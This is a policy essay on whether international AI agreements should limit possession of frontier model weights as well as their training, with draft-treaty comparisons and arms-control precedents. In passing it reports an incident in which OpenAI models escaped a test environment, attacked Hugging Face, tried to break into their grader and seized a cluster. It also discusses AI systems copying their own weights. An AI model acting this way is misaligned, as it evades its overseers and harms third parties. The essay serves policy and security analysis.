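# Limiting possession of frontier AI models versus limiting their training in international agreements

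## What an AI agreement could limit: training, holding and running models

Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have drafted international agreements meant to keep the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of human control over the systems. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed these drafts in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found that most of them regulate training, the computation that creates a model. An agreement that regulates only training does not cover a state or company that buys or steals a finished model, stores it, runs it, passes it on or publishes it.

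### From a training run to a file to a service

An AI model of the kind these drafts concern is a very large calculation. A computer turns text into numbers and combines them with a long list of other numbers, called the model's weights, to produce an output. Developers start with random weights, run text through the calculation, measure how badly it predicts each next fragment, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Training consists of repeating these steps over trillions of fragments.

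Training a hypothetical model with a trillion weights on 17 trillion fragments of text would take about 10^26 FLOP (floating-point operations, each one addition or multiplication of two numbers). This follows from a rule of thumb that training takes six FLOP per weight for each fragment, two to predict the next fragment and four to work out how to correct the weights. Many real models use only some of their weights for each fragment, which lowers the figure. Nvidia's H100, the chip that several draft treaties use as a yardstick, can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak and perhaps 4 × 10^14 in a real training run. At the lower rate, 25,000 H100s would finish the training in ten million seconds, a little under four months.

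That first long run produces a model that continues text well but is not yet very useful. In post-training, the developer trains the same weights further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever the model did when it succeeded at a task. Much of a model's skill at programming and long tasks comes from this stage, as does its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who has the weights can post-train them again and train the model to stop refusing.

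Once trained, the hypothetical model is a file of weights. At one byte per weight, the file takes up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. The 25,000 chips can then be used for other work, and making a second copy of the model takes only the time needed to copy the file.

Using the file to produce outputs is called inference, or running the model, and does not change the weights. It needs far less hardware than training. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen of them can hold the file, though an operator would probably use sixteen, in two standard eight-chip servers. Producing text takes roughly two FLOP per weight for each fragment, so an answer of a thousand fragments takes about 2 × 10^15 FLOP, one fifty-billionth of the training run. Sixteen chips are enough to run one copy for private use, but a company with millions of customers needs many thousands because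 it runs many copies at once.

### The acts an agreement can restrict

A treaty could set separate rules for training a model, holding it, running it and selling access to it, so its drafters have to distinguish these activities. They look like a single activity at a company that builds its own models, because each follows naturally from the one before.

| Act | What a rule would forbid | Chips the act takes, for the invented model |
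|---|---|---|
| Training | Starting or continuing a run above a threshold | About 25,000 for four months |
| Acquiring | Obtaining the weights of such a model from someone else, by purchase, gift or theft | None |
| Transferring | Handing the weights to someone else | None |
| Holding | Keeping the weights, however the holder came by them | None |
| Running | Using the weights to produce outputs | About 16 for one copy, thousands for a public service |
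| Releasing | Opening a service to the public, or publishing the weights for download | Thousands for a service, none for publishing |

A ban on acquiring a model applies when a party obtains the file, while a limit on holding one applies every day afterwards. A state that already had the model when the agreement took effect would break the limit on holding but not the ban on acquiring. Releasing a model can mean selling access to it or publishing its weights. A company that sells access through a website keeps the weights on its own servers and can shut the service off. Once it publishes the weights, other people have copies that it cannot recall.

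Rules on release are familiar from domestic politics. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). A government power to block release would keep a dangerous model off the market, but the developer would still possess the model.

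### Why most drafts settled on training

Training on this scale takes a great many chips, which are physical objects that few companies can make. Scholefield and colleagues quote an earlier paper that calls computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". The invented model's 25,000 chips would draw tens of megawatts, so the site would be hard to hide. An outsider can cut off the supply of chips because a handful of firms control it. An inspector who knows how many chips a site has and how long they ran can work out the largest training run that could have happened there.

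The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superhuman AI built with present methods would probably be catastrophic, took this reasoning furthest in a draft treaty of November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* says the draft targets hardware because software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, whereas most AI chips are designed by Nvidia and made by TSMC, which depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Parties would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into monitored facilities. They would also track the production and sale of chips and let inspectors check what the chips are doing. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025 and are just enough to run the invented model, so the two servers in the example would be exactly at the limit and would not have to be monitored.

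Timing matters as much as visibility. A training run lasts weeks or months, so inspectors can stop it before the model is finished. Under MIRI's draft, a developer planning a run above a lower, monitored threshold would report its code, its data and the expected FLOP, and both American and Chinese inspectors on site would have to approve. A joint technical body could then request data on the partly trained model at set points and pause the run if the findings were alarming. Scholefield and colleagues propose something similar, with a network of national AI safety institutes that could pause development. Inspectors have no such opportunity once the model is a finished file, and they can watch a company delete one copy without learning anything about the others.

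Drafters can also set a numerical limit on training compute. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, so a threshold in FLOP can serve as a first filter, and developers know roughly whether a run will exceed it before the run begins. The link between compute and capability is only an observed trend, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability, so most drafters expect to revise their thresholds often. MIRI's team also proposed restricting some research on algorithms, arguing that large runs are not the only route to rapid gains.

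These are good reasons to limit training, but they apply unevenly to holding and running models. The argument from chips applies to running a model for millions of customers, only weakly to running one copy, and not at all to storing a model on a drive. The argument from timing applies only to models that nobody has made yet. That suits MIRI's draft, which aims to prevent superintelligence, but it is less suitable for an agreement whose parties also worry about what a hostile government or a criminal group could do with today's frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time).

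### Where things stand in December 2026

No treaty in force limits the training or possession of AI models. The nearest thing in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight in the two-page accord. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models do what their developers intend) during training and deployment. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it again, and a committee of independent directors should receive the reports. None of these layers limits the size of a training run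 or which models a company may keep. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. He also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

The accord came two weeks after a more ambitious proposal from one of its signatories. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," wrote Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors, and in an incident that summer a swarm of agents at OpenAI had carried out cyberattacks nobody asked for and tried to break into the program that graded them. His plan has three steps:

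1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause in AI development both infeasible and undesirable. He outlined legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its own successors without an effective human check. He also wanted the United States to keep its export controls while working with China on safety.

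In September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose companies include xAI, responded favourably to Amodei's first essay, as Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, which objected to letting the industry set its own speed. Altman also suggested to *Fortune* that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. OpenAI still favoured pacing in December, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

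Amodei's proposed pacing applies to future models, so a company that follows it would keep every model it has already trained and continue running them. The closest his plan comes to addressing possession is its embedded evaluators, who would have access to finished models as well as the training process. They would check commitments and report incidents, but the plan contains no commitment about how many copies of a model exist or who has them.

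The two governments were less receptive. On September 14 Trump wrote that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail the country needed, and the same day a spokesman for China's foreign ministry dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering". ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reported both remarks, along with a suspicion in China that a slowdown would preserve the American lead. A week later, on the eve of Xi's state visit to Washington, Campbell (2026) wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but that narrower cooperation on the worst risks was possible.

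Narrower cooperation followed. During the visit, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI inside their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The official Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has one item on AI, which sets up a standing AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the same body the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump said he would leave AI regulation where it was, and Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Mills's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026).

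By November 11 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was describing the dialogue as launched, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Later that month, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans must stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side has explained how that will work. The Shenzhen understanding would apply to models that exist now, but it limits only their use, not their possession. The incident channel could in principle be used to report a stolen model, but the published list does not define an incident or oblige either side to report one. Suggestions for the dialogue's next topics do not turn to possession either. Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) (the title asks what the two countries should discuss next), proposed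 discussing developers' duties before they release a system.

Distrust explains part of this caution. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, points out that restraint makes sense for either country only if it is confident that the other is restrained too. She proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs, such as a sharp rise in computing use, that would oblige both to slow development. Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. A training limit with no other terms comes close to doing that, because each party would keep the models it had when it signed. The one behind would have a strong motive to catch up by means other than training.

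An international agreement that limits only the training of frontier models would not cover someone who steals a model's weights, because the thief has trained nothing. This makes it urgent to decide whether the agreement should also limit who may hold or run the models. But it is far from obvious that a limit on possession would reach the thief either, or that anyone could check compliance with it.

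## How stolen weights get past a limit on training

Suppose two states join an agreement that bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A company in one of them trained a model with 10^26 FLOP before the agreement began, and the agreement lets the company keep it. Agents of the other state then copy the model's weights. Their government has not started or continued a training run, or helped anyone else with one, so it has not broken the ban. It now has a model trained with 100 times the compute limit, which the agreement would have barred it from training.

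This counts against a training limit only if two more premises hold. The first is that the copy is as useful as the original. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, says access to the weights is "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself". Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, were more careful. In a passage included in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), they wrote that in some cases, "though not all", a thief could use the full model "at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it". A thief can use and adapt the model, but would struggle to build a much better one from the weights alone, without the training data, the code or the engineers who know how to make the next model.

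The other premise is that the parties want more from the agreement than to prevent superintelligence. Copying a model's weights does not make the most capable model in the world any more capable, so theft does little damage to that aim. It does a lot of damage if the parties also wanted to keep a balance between themselves.

### Copying time and training time

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the full text of MIRI's draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They also calculated how much computation someone could do with sixteen H100s, the most that a party may leave unmonitored. They assumed low-precision arithmetic at half of peak speed, which gives about 10^15 FLOP per second for each chip, and called this "realistic but optimistic". Sixteen chips would then take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach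 10^24. At the same rate, they would take 200 years to reach 10^26, or about 500 years at the slower rate assumed earlier for the invented model's training.

The invented model's one-terabyte file takes about two and a quarter hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, which many offices have. Operators often store each weight in half a byte to make a model cheaper to run, with some loss of quality. That shrinks the file to 500 gigabytes and the copying time to 67 minutes. A thief with sixteen chips can therefore get in about an hour a model that those chips would take two centuries to train.

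Barnett (2026), a researcher at MIRI, points out in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. *The Closing Window* puts the weights of the top open models at around a terabyte.

Network limits that would hamper training would barely slow the copying of stolen weights. MIRI's draft treats chips in separate machines as a single cluster if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total. A link just under that limit would carry a terabyte of weights in a little over five minutes. Scher and Thiergart (2025) point out this mismatch in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Few people would spread a training run across groups of chips that needed ten hours to exchange each round of updates, but weights that someone could move out in ten hours would not be secure.

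### The same theft under two draft treaties

Two draft agreements lead to opposite results when weights are stolen. MIRI's 2025 draft limits training and post-training. A 2023 draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil requires each party to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, whether civilian or military. The table applies both drafts to a stolen copy of the 10^26 FLOP model.

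| What the thief does with the copy | MIRI, 2025 | Miotti and Wasil, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | Allowed | Banned |
| Runs it on sixteen H100s | Allowed, without monitoring | Banned |
| Runs it on thousands of chips | Allowed, in a monitored facility | Banned |
| Post-trains it with up to 10^22 FLOP | Allowed, without a report | Banned |
| Post-trains it with 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors approve | Banned |
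| Post-trains it with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned | Banned |
| Gives it to a third state | Allowed, unless this assists banned research | Banned |

MIRI's draft defines a training run as any computation that "optimizes an AI's parameters". Copying stolen weights changes no parameters, so the training rules do not apply until the thief starts to modify the model. The rules are then stricter than for a new model, because the draft counts any training of a model older than the agreement as post-training, which it caps at 10^23 FLOP.

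The thief can still do a lot of training below that ceiling. At six FLOP per weight for each fragment of text, 10^22 FLOP would train the hypothetical model on about 1.7 billion fragments, roughly the text of 12,000 books. Removing a model's refusals takes much less compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), which deals with American and European rules, lists fine-tuning among several ways to raise a model's abilities with little training compute. MIRI's draft also limits each run separately and has no rule for adding up successive runs.

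A thief willing to break the rules could train the model further on the same sixteen chips. Scher and colleagues chose that cluster size partly because it makes a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP impractically slow. But the ceiling for post-training is ten times lower, at 10^23 FLOP, and sixteen chips would reach it in 73 days at the speed they assume. Memory might be the tighter constraint, since the hypothetical model nearly fills sixteen H100s before training begins.

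Other articles in MIRI's draft are relevant to the theft but don't quite cover it. Article I bars parties from developing or deploying superintelligence "by any means", so running a stolen superintelligence would be a breach. But the draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and a thief would deny that a model already on sale fits that definition. Article I also bans activities that "materially advance" toward superintelligence, but the activities the agreement describes involve training, chips and research. A thief who used the model for banned research would break the research rules, just as the model's owner would.

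Article XIII includes a promise that "Parties will not gain access to AI models they did not train", except with the owner's permission. This promise is about testing, though out of context it looks like a general ban on acquiring other parties' models. The article lets the agreement's technical body evaluate models from declared training runs, and the promise assures owners that other governments will not obtain their models that way. The article would not cover the hypothetical model unless its owner had declared further training on it.

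The victim could complain under Article XI. The accused government would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Executive Council can then act against a violation, but a theft doesn't count as a violation unless it breaks one of the agreement's articles. The council's first members would be the United States and China, and it decides by consensus, so either could block a finding against itself.

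Article XII allows sabotage or military strikes as a last resort if there is credible evidence that someone is working toward superintelligence in breach of the agreement. MIRI explained in a later post that the targets could include models as well as hardware. But a copied commercial model would not normally be evidence of work toward superintelligence.

Under Article XV, a state that withdraws must spend twelve months helping the others ensure it cannot deploy systems above the thresholds, mainly by surrendering or disabling its large clusters. Oddly, a state that steals weights and stays in the agreement has no such duty. The council could close these gaps by amending the treaty under Article XIV, again by consensus.

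Scher and colleagues deliberately left the running of models largely unrestricted in their draft agreement. They judged that existing models were not dangerous enough to need such controls, and they wanted the agreement in place before anyone trained one that was. They wrote that once a model can cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments must control running as well as training. Their draft is therefore weakest against theft if it takes effect after someone has trained such a model.

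Under Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty, a thief would be in violation as soon as the stolen copy arrived. The draft also applies to the victim. No party may hold a 10^26 FLOP model, so a thief could steal one only from a party that was cheating or from a state outside the treaty. This addresses theft thoroughly, but it requires parties to give up every model above the limit.

The protection is weaker for systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, where the parties must regulate "development and use" but not possession. Someone who stole a 10^23 FLOP model could keep the file and would have to show proper safeguards only when using it.

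The treaty also bans possession, but none of its monitoring provisions deals with who has a copy of which weights. Parties must report their large concentrations of chips, let others verify what happens there, and work out rules for independent evaluators.

### Other rules that would reach the copy

For stolen weights, the closest alternative to a possession limit is a ban on acquisition, which already exists in nuclear law. A treaty that banned only the building of nuclear weapons would let a state buy or steal one. Article I of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) therefore forbids the recognised nuclear powers to help other states "manufacture or otherwise acquire" such weapons, and Article II forbids the other states to do either. Scher and colleagues quote the phrase as a precedent for their own Article I, which has no equivalent of "otherwise acquire". If parties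 promised not to train or otherwise acquire an over-threshold model, stealing one would be a breach.

Such an acquisition ban is easier to sign than a possession limit because nobody has to give anything up on the first day. It must be paired with a ban on transfers, or an owner could give the model to an ally and claim it was stolen. The main weakness of an acquisition ban is that violations are hard to prove. A state found with the weights could say it had obtained them before the agreement began, and its accuser would have to show when and how it got them. If the parties had declared their models at the outset and banned all others, the accuser would only need to show that the state had a model missing from its list. This is an advantage of a possession limit, though it comes from the list as much as from the limit.

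A possession limit also covers copies that nobody set out to acquire. Barnett discusses future AI systems that could obtain computing resources and copy their own weights onto new servers. The owner of such a server would not have bought, received or stolen anything, so a ban on acquisition would fit the case badly. A possession limit would oblige the state to remove the copy once it knew about it.

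A limit on running models applies at the point where most of the harm occurs. A stolen file can be sold or saved for later, but it cannot be used to design a weapon or attack a network until someone runs it. Barnett describes enforcing such a limit either by detecting forbidden kinds of work or by verifying that chips run only approved models. The second method would not catch a stolen copy of an approved model, because the copy is identical to the original. To catch it, approval would have to cover both the model and its operator.

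Most proposals already rely on chip monitoring. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the Existential Risk Observatory, compared the checks in eight proposals. The checks cover what known chips are doing, where new chips go and whether anyone has hidden some. None of them covers who holds a model's weights, which is a reasonable omission in a study of hardware controls. But Koopmanschap and Barten's guiding principle, that inspectors must control every place with enough capacity to break the agreement, shows why theft is such a problem for these proposals.

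The sixteen chips that can run the hypothetical model draw only about 11 kilowatts, and a thief who only stores the file needs no chips at all. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100s. They concluded that as the capacity needed for a violation shrinks, the search for hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail.

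Unlike rules about weights, chip controls also constrain governments outside the agreement. A possession limit binds only the parties and, through their laws, the people they govern. The NPT has the same weakness, since India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea did so after joining and then leaving. Under MIRI's draft, the parties would refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders. MIRI expects that outsiders without many chips could not run existing high-end models at a competitive cost, and that their stock would shrink as chips wore out. This would hinder a state that wanted to offer a stolen model to its whole population, but not a laboratory that wanted to run one copy.

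Even a well-drafted rule may be unenforceable. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* makes this point about a different evasion, training spread over many small sites, which the draft treaty bans: "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable." With weights, the difficulty starts with the theft itself. The owner may never notice it, because copying a file leaves the original in place, whereas stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the owner's accounts.

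A government caught with stolen weights could not easily prove that it had deleted them. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. An innocent government would have similar trouble proving that it never had a copy. Rules on acquiring or holding weights would therefore depend heavily on intelligence work, defectors and the thief's carelessness.

An acquisition ban or a possession limit would still change what happens if a theft is discovered by luck. If a defector brought the victim complete proof, for example, the victim could demand inspections and penalties under either rule, whereas under MIRI's draft it would have no violation to allege.

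### Keeping the weights from thieves

A duty to secure weights applies before any are stolen. It falls on known companies at known sites, and most of these companies want to keep their models to themselves. Inspectors could check whether a company meets a security standard far more easily than they could search the world for a stolen copy.

Neither draft gives weight theft much attention. MIRI's text requires its technical body to have good security but sets no standard for how companies protect their own weights. Miotti and Wasil mention information security as one example of the safeguards that parties might require for models in their middle band. *Certified Safe* describes government approval before training as a protection against theft. This makes a training limit a security rule as well, since a regulator could refuse to let a developer create a model that the developer could not protect.

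The standard is hard to meet. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sorted attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and matched a level of security to each. According to *Certified Safe*, the RAND report found that current practice fell short and that even large investments might not stop the most capable states. Two years later IFP, a Washington think tank, was still recommending that American defence and intelligence agencies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility.

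Scher and Thiergart mention a proposal by Greenblatt to limit how much data can leave the site where a model runs. This defence is simple in principle. If a site could send out only ten gigabytes a day, the hypothetical model would take a hundred days to leave. The protection weakens if someone can shrink the file. Barnett adds that a developer might extract weights from its own secure hardware, much more easily than an outsider could. Monitoring that begins after training may also be too late, because copies could already have left.

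Leaks and intrusions have been publicly reported, but the best-known cases differ from the theft in the argument. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA models, and within about a week copies of the weights were circulating on a public forum. The largest model had 65 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is below the 10^24 FLOP threshold in both drafts, so even Miotti and Wasil's draft would not have banned possessing it.

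In September 2026 American security agencies said that six Chinese companies had used distillation on a large scale to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation uses a model's answers without copying its weights, so a rule about copies of the original would not apply.

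The OpenAI incident that Amodei cited in his case for pacing became public through one of its targets, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems, and days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried it out, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*. The models had broken out of a testing environment, and OpenAI called the episode an "unprecedented cyber incident", as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*. According to IFP, several unreleased models worked together and took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters on the way. IFP also mentions similar but smaller incidents that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute reported afterwards.

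IFP does not describe any theft of weights in these incidents. They still matter for security because the intruder at OpenAI was a model that the company was testing on its own premises, and a security standard designed only to stop foreign spies and disloyal staff would not have covered it.

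## What counts as possessing a model

A possession limit needs a definition of possession, and the existing drafts do not have one. The 2023 draft treaty that would ban possession of models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP defines terms from "advanced hardware" to "whistleblower" but not "possession". This gap matters more for model weights than for most objects, because different parties can store the weights, control access to them and use them. A storage company can have the encrypted file while the developer has the decryption key, and a customer in a third country can be the only person who uses the model.

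An agreement could define possessing a model as having a copy of the weights, as controlling who may copy, run or delete them, or as being able to make the model produce outputs. A company that keeps its model on its own servers and runs it there meets all three definitions, but they give different answers in the cases below.

| Case | Possessor if the file decides | Possessor if control decides | Possessor if use decides |
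|---|---|---|---|
| A state keeps weights on a drive and has no chips | The state | The state | Nobody |
| A host stores encrypted weights and the developer keeps the key | The host | The developer | The developer, once it fetches the file |
| Ten holders each have a tenth of the file | Nobody | Whoever can call in the parts | The ten together |
| A company runs its model on rented servers abroad | The foreign host | The company, and partly the host | The company |
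| A customer pays to use a model through a website | The provider | The provider | The provider and every customer |
| A company holds a model and its government can restrict it | The company | The company or the government | The company |
| An intelligence service has a stolen copy | The service | The service | The service, if it has chips |
| A server's owner does not know that a copy is there | The server's owner | Whoever put it there | Whoever put it there |

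As a working definition, a party possesses a model when it has the weights, or can obtain them on request, in a form it can run. This definition starts with holding the file and adjusts for control, so it includes a party that can obtain weights stored elsewhere and excludes one that stores weights it cannot run.

### Dormant, locked and divided copies

Use is a poor basis for defining possession. Under that definition, a state with a model's weights on a drive but no chips to run them would not possess the model. It could come to possess it by renting sixteen chips for an afternoon, although the weights had not changed. Inspectors would have to follow every chip rental to know who possessed what, and the limit on possession would in effect become a limit on running models.

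Arms treaties ban holding a weapon whether or not the holder plans to use it. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 promise never to "develop, produce, otherwise acquire, stockpile or retain" chemical weapons. The word "retain" covers a shell that a state filled decades earlier and has no plan to fire. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, set a date after which no such missiles "shall be possessed by either Party". After that date, a missile in a warehouse breached the treaty as much as one on a launcher. By the same reasoning, storing a model's weights on a drive would count as possessing the model, even if no one runs it.

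The chemical treaty also lets parties keep toxic chemicals for purposes such as medicine or testing gas masks, if the amounts fit the purpose, with a ceiling of one tonne for the most dangerous group. A small amount of a chemical can do only limited harm, but an allowance of "a few copies for research" would not limit anything because models are so easy to copy. An exemption for models would have to depend on who holds the copy and how well they guard it.

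Encryption makes possession harder to define. An encrypted copy of the hypothetical model is a terabyte of what looks like random data, which a 32-byte key can turn back into the model. If holding the file counts as possession, every backup company that stores an encrypted copy possesses a frontier model. The NPT suggests a better answer, because it forbids the nuclear powers to transfer either the weapons or "control over such weapons". The United States keeps nuclear bombs at air bases in several European countries. It argues that the hosts receive neither the bombs nor control over them, because American personnel guard the bombs and coded locks keep them unusable until the president releases them. Critics dispute this, but the arrangement has lasted as long as the treaty.

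When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, thousands of nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian soil, but Moscow kept the launch codes. Other governments did not accept this arrangement as stable, partly because Ukrainian engineers might in time have replaced the locks, and by 1996 Ukraine had sent the warheads to Russia. Encryption is harder to get around, since nobody has published a practical way to work out a well-chosen 32-byte key from the encrypted file. But the key fits on a slip of paper, and the host may have copied it. Possession of the weights should therefore depend on who has the key, and the parties will often disagree about who does. A party could also offer to destroy the key and leave the encrypted file where it is. This would amount to deleting the weights, and like deletion it could not be verified, because nobody can show that no other copy of the key survives.

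Splitting a file is ordinary practice, and the invented model already runs across two servers, each with about half of the weights. If two firms owned one server each, both could truthfully say they had no complete model. The nearest precedent for limiting partial holdings is the rule on smallpox DNA. Only two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Siberia, may keep the live virus. The World Health Organization (WHO) lets other laboratories work with pieces of its DNA for purposes such as diagnostic tests, but none may hold more than 20 per cent of the genome at any one time, which is roughly 37,000 of its approximately 186,000 letters.

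A 20 per cent rule would work badly for weights. It applies to each institution, so five laboratories in one country could together hold a whole model. An agreement on models would at least have to add up the holdings in each party's territory. Data centres also often protect files with erasure coding, which can turn one file into twenty pieces, each a sixth of the original size. Any six pieces can rebuild the file, but if each piece had a different holder, every holder would be under 20 per cent. Encryption defeats the rule more completely, because the host has all of the bytes and the person with the key has almost none.

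The fraction of a model that someone holds also does not measure its usefulness. A fifth of a virus's genome cannot make a virus, but engineers can remove whole layers from some language models with little loss on standard tests. A definition needs to cover arrangements to combine the pieces, which requires evidence about people as well as files.

In one respect, the smallpox approach suits model weights better than it suits smallpox. Nobody can reconstruct missing weights from a published description of the model without something like the original training run. But scientists sequenced the smallpox virus and published the result in the 1990s, so anyone denied physical pieces of the virus can work from the published sequence. In 2018 a Canadian team described how it had built horsepox, a related virus, from DNA ordered from a commercial supplier.

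### Hosts, customers and companies

When a developer keeps model weights on rented servers abroad, at least two states are involved. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to destroy the chemical weapons it "owns or possesses" and also those "located in any place under its jurisdiction or control". A similar rule for weights would make both the developer's state and the host's state responsible for the same copy, so neither could avoid the limit by claiming that only the other was responsible.

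If possession depends on where the weights are stored, each host state must answer for what customers put on commercial servers. If it depends on who holds the decryption key, the state does not have to answer for files that its companies cannot read. But a server has to decrypt weights to run them. Some recent AI chips can keep the weights encrypted everywhere outside the processor, so even the machine's owner cannot easily copy them. The host state can then switch off a frontier model running on its territory but perhaps not take it. Counting this as full possession would be odd, but ignoring it would be imprudent, because the state has the machine and plenty of time to attack it.

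The INF Treaty used the narrower wording "by either Party" instead of the jurisdiction formula, which left a gap. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty obliged the Soviet Union to eliminate. The Soviet Union said it had handed them over before the treaty was signed. The missiles were outside its own holdings, and the treaty did not bind East Germany. A party to an agreement limiting possession of AI models could likewise leave an over-threshold model with a friendly state outside the agreement and use it from there.

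Someone who pays for access to a model through a website has no copy of its weights and cannot make one. If being able to use a model counted as possessing it, every subscriber would possess it, which would be absurd as a treaty rule. But a state that bought unlimited access would have most of what a stolen copy would give it, so drafters still need to consider access even though it falls outside possession.

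There are cases in between. Some providers train a private variant of a model on examples a customer uploads, but keep the variant on their own servers. The customer never receives the weights, so under the working definition the provider possesses the variant. When a provider installs a model inside a government's secure network, on the government's premises, the government possesses it unless the provider keeps the only key, regardless of who owns it under the contract.

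Agreements of this kind bind states, so a company's models also count, in some sense, as its state's. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to prohibit private people on its territory, and its nationals abroad, from doing what the party itself may not do. A possession limit needs the same requirement, because otherwise a state could declare that it possesses nothing while its companies held a dozen models above the threshold.

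Companies may resist any wording under which the state "possesses" their models, because officials might later treat it as permission to use them. The clause can avoid this by making the state responsible for a company's holding of a model without giving the state any right to the weights. Under long-standing common law, a shop assistant has custody of the goods while the employer has possession. Similarly, an engineer who can open the weights for work has custody while the company has possession, but an engineer who takes a copy home has acquired one.

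### Secret holders and unwitting ones

Most of the questions about an intelligence service with a stolen copy are easy to answer. A state is responsible under international law for the acts of its agencies, even when they exceed their orders. A definition based on ownership would miss the thief, since the victim still owns the model, but the Chemical Weapons Convention's phrase "owns or possesses" would cover it. The practical difficulty is that national AI laws tend to exclude such agencies. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts systems used exclusively for national security. A party that implemented the agreement by copying its domestic rules might exempt the holder that other parties feared most, so the clause has to name military and intelligence bodies.

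A server owner who doesn't know that a copy of a model is on the server has done nothing wrong, whether a thief hid it there or, in the scenario Barnett discusses, an AI system copied itself. Criminal law usually punishes possession only if the person knew about it. Treaties have dealt with a similar problem in abandoned weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, Japan must pay to destroy the chemical shells its army left in China during the Second World War, while China has reporting duties because the shells are on its territory. A party that finds abandoned weapons after joining has 180 days to report them. The period for model weights should be days, because unlike buried shells, they can be sent to another continent before the report is written.

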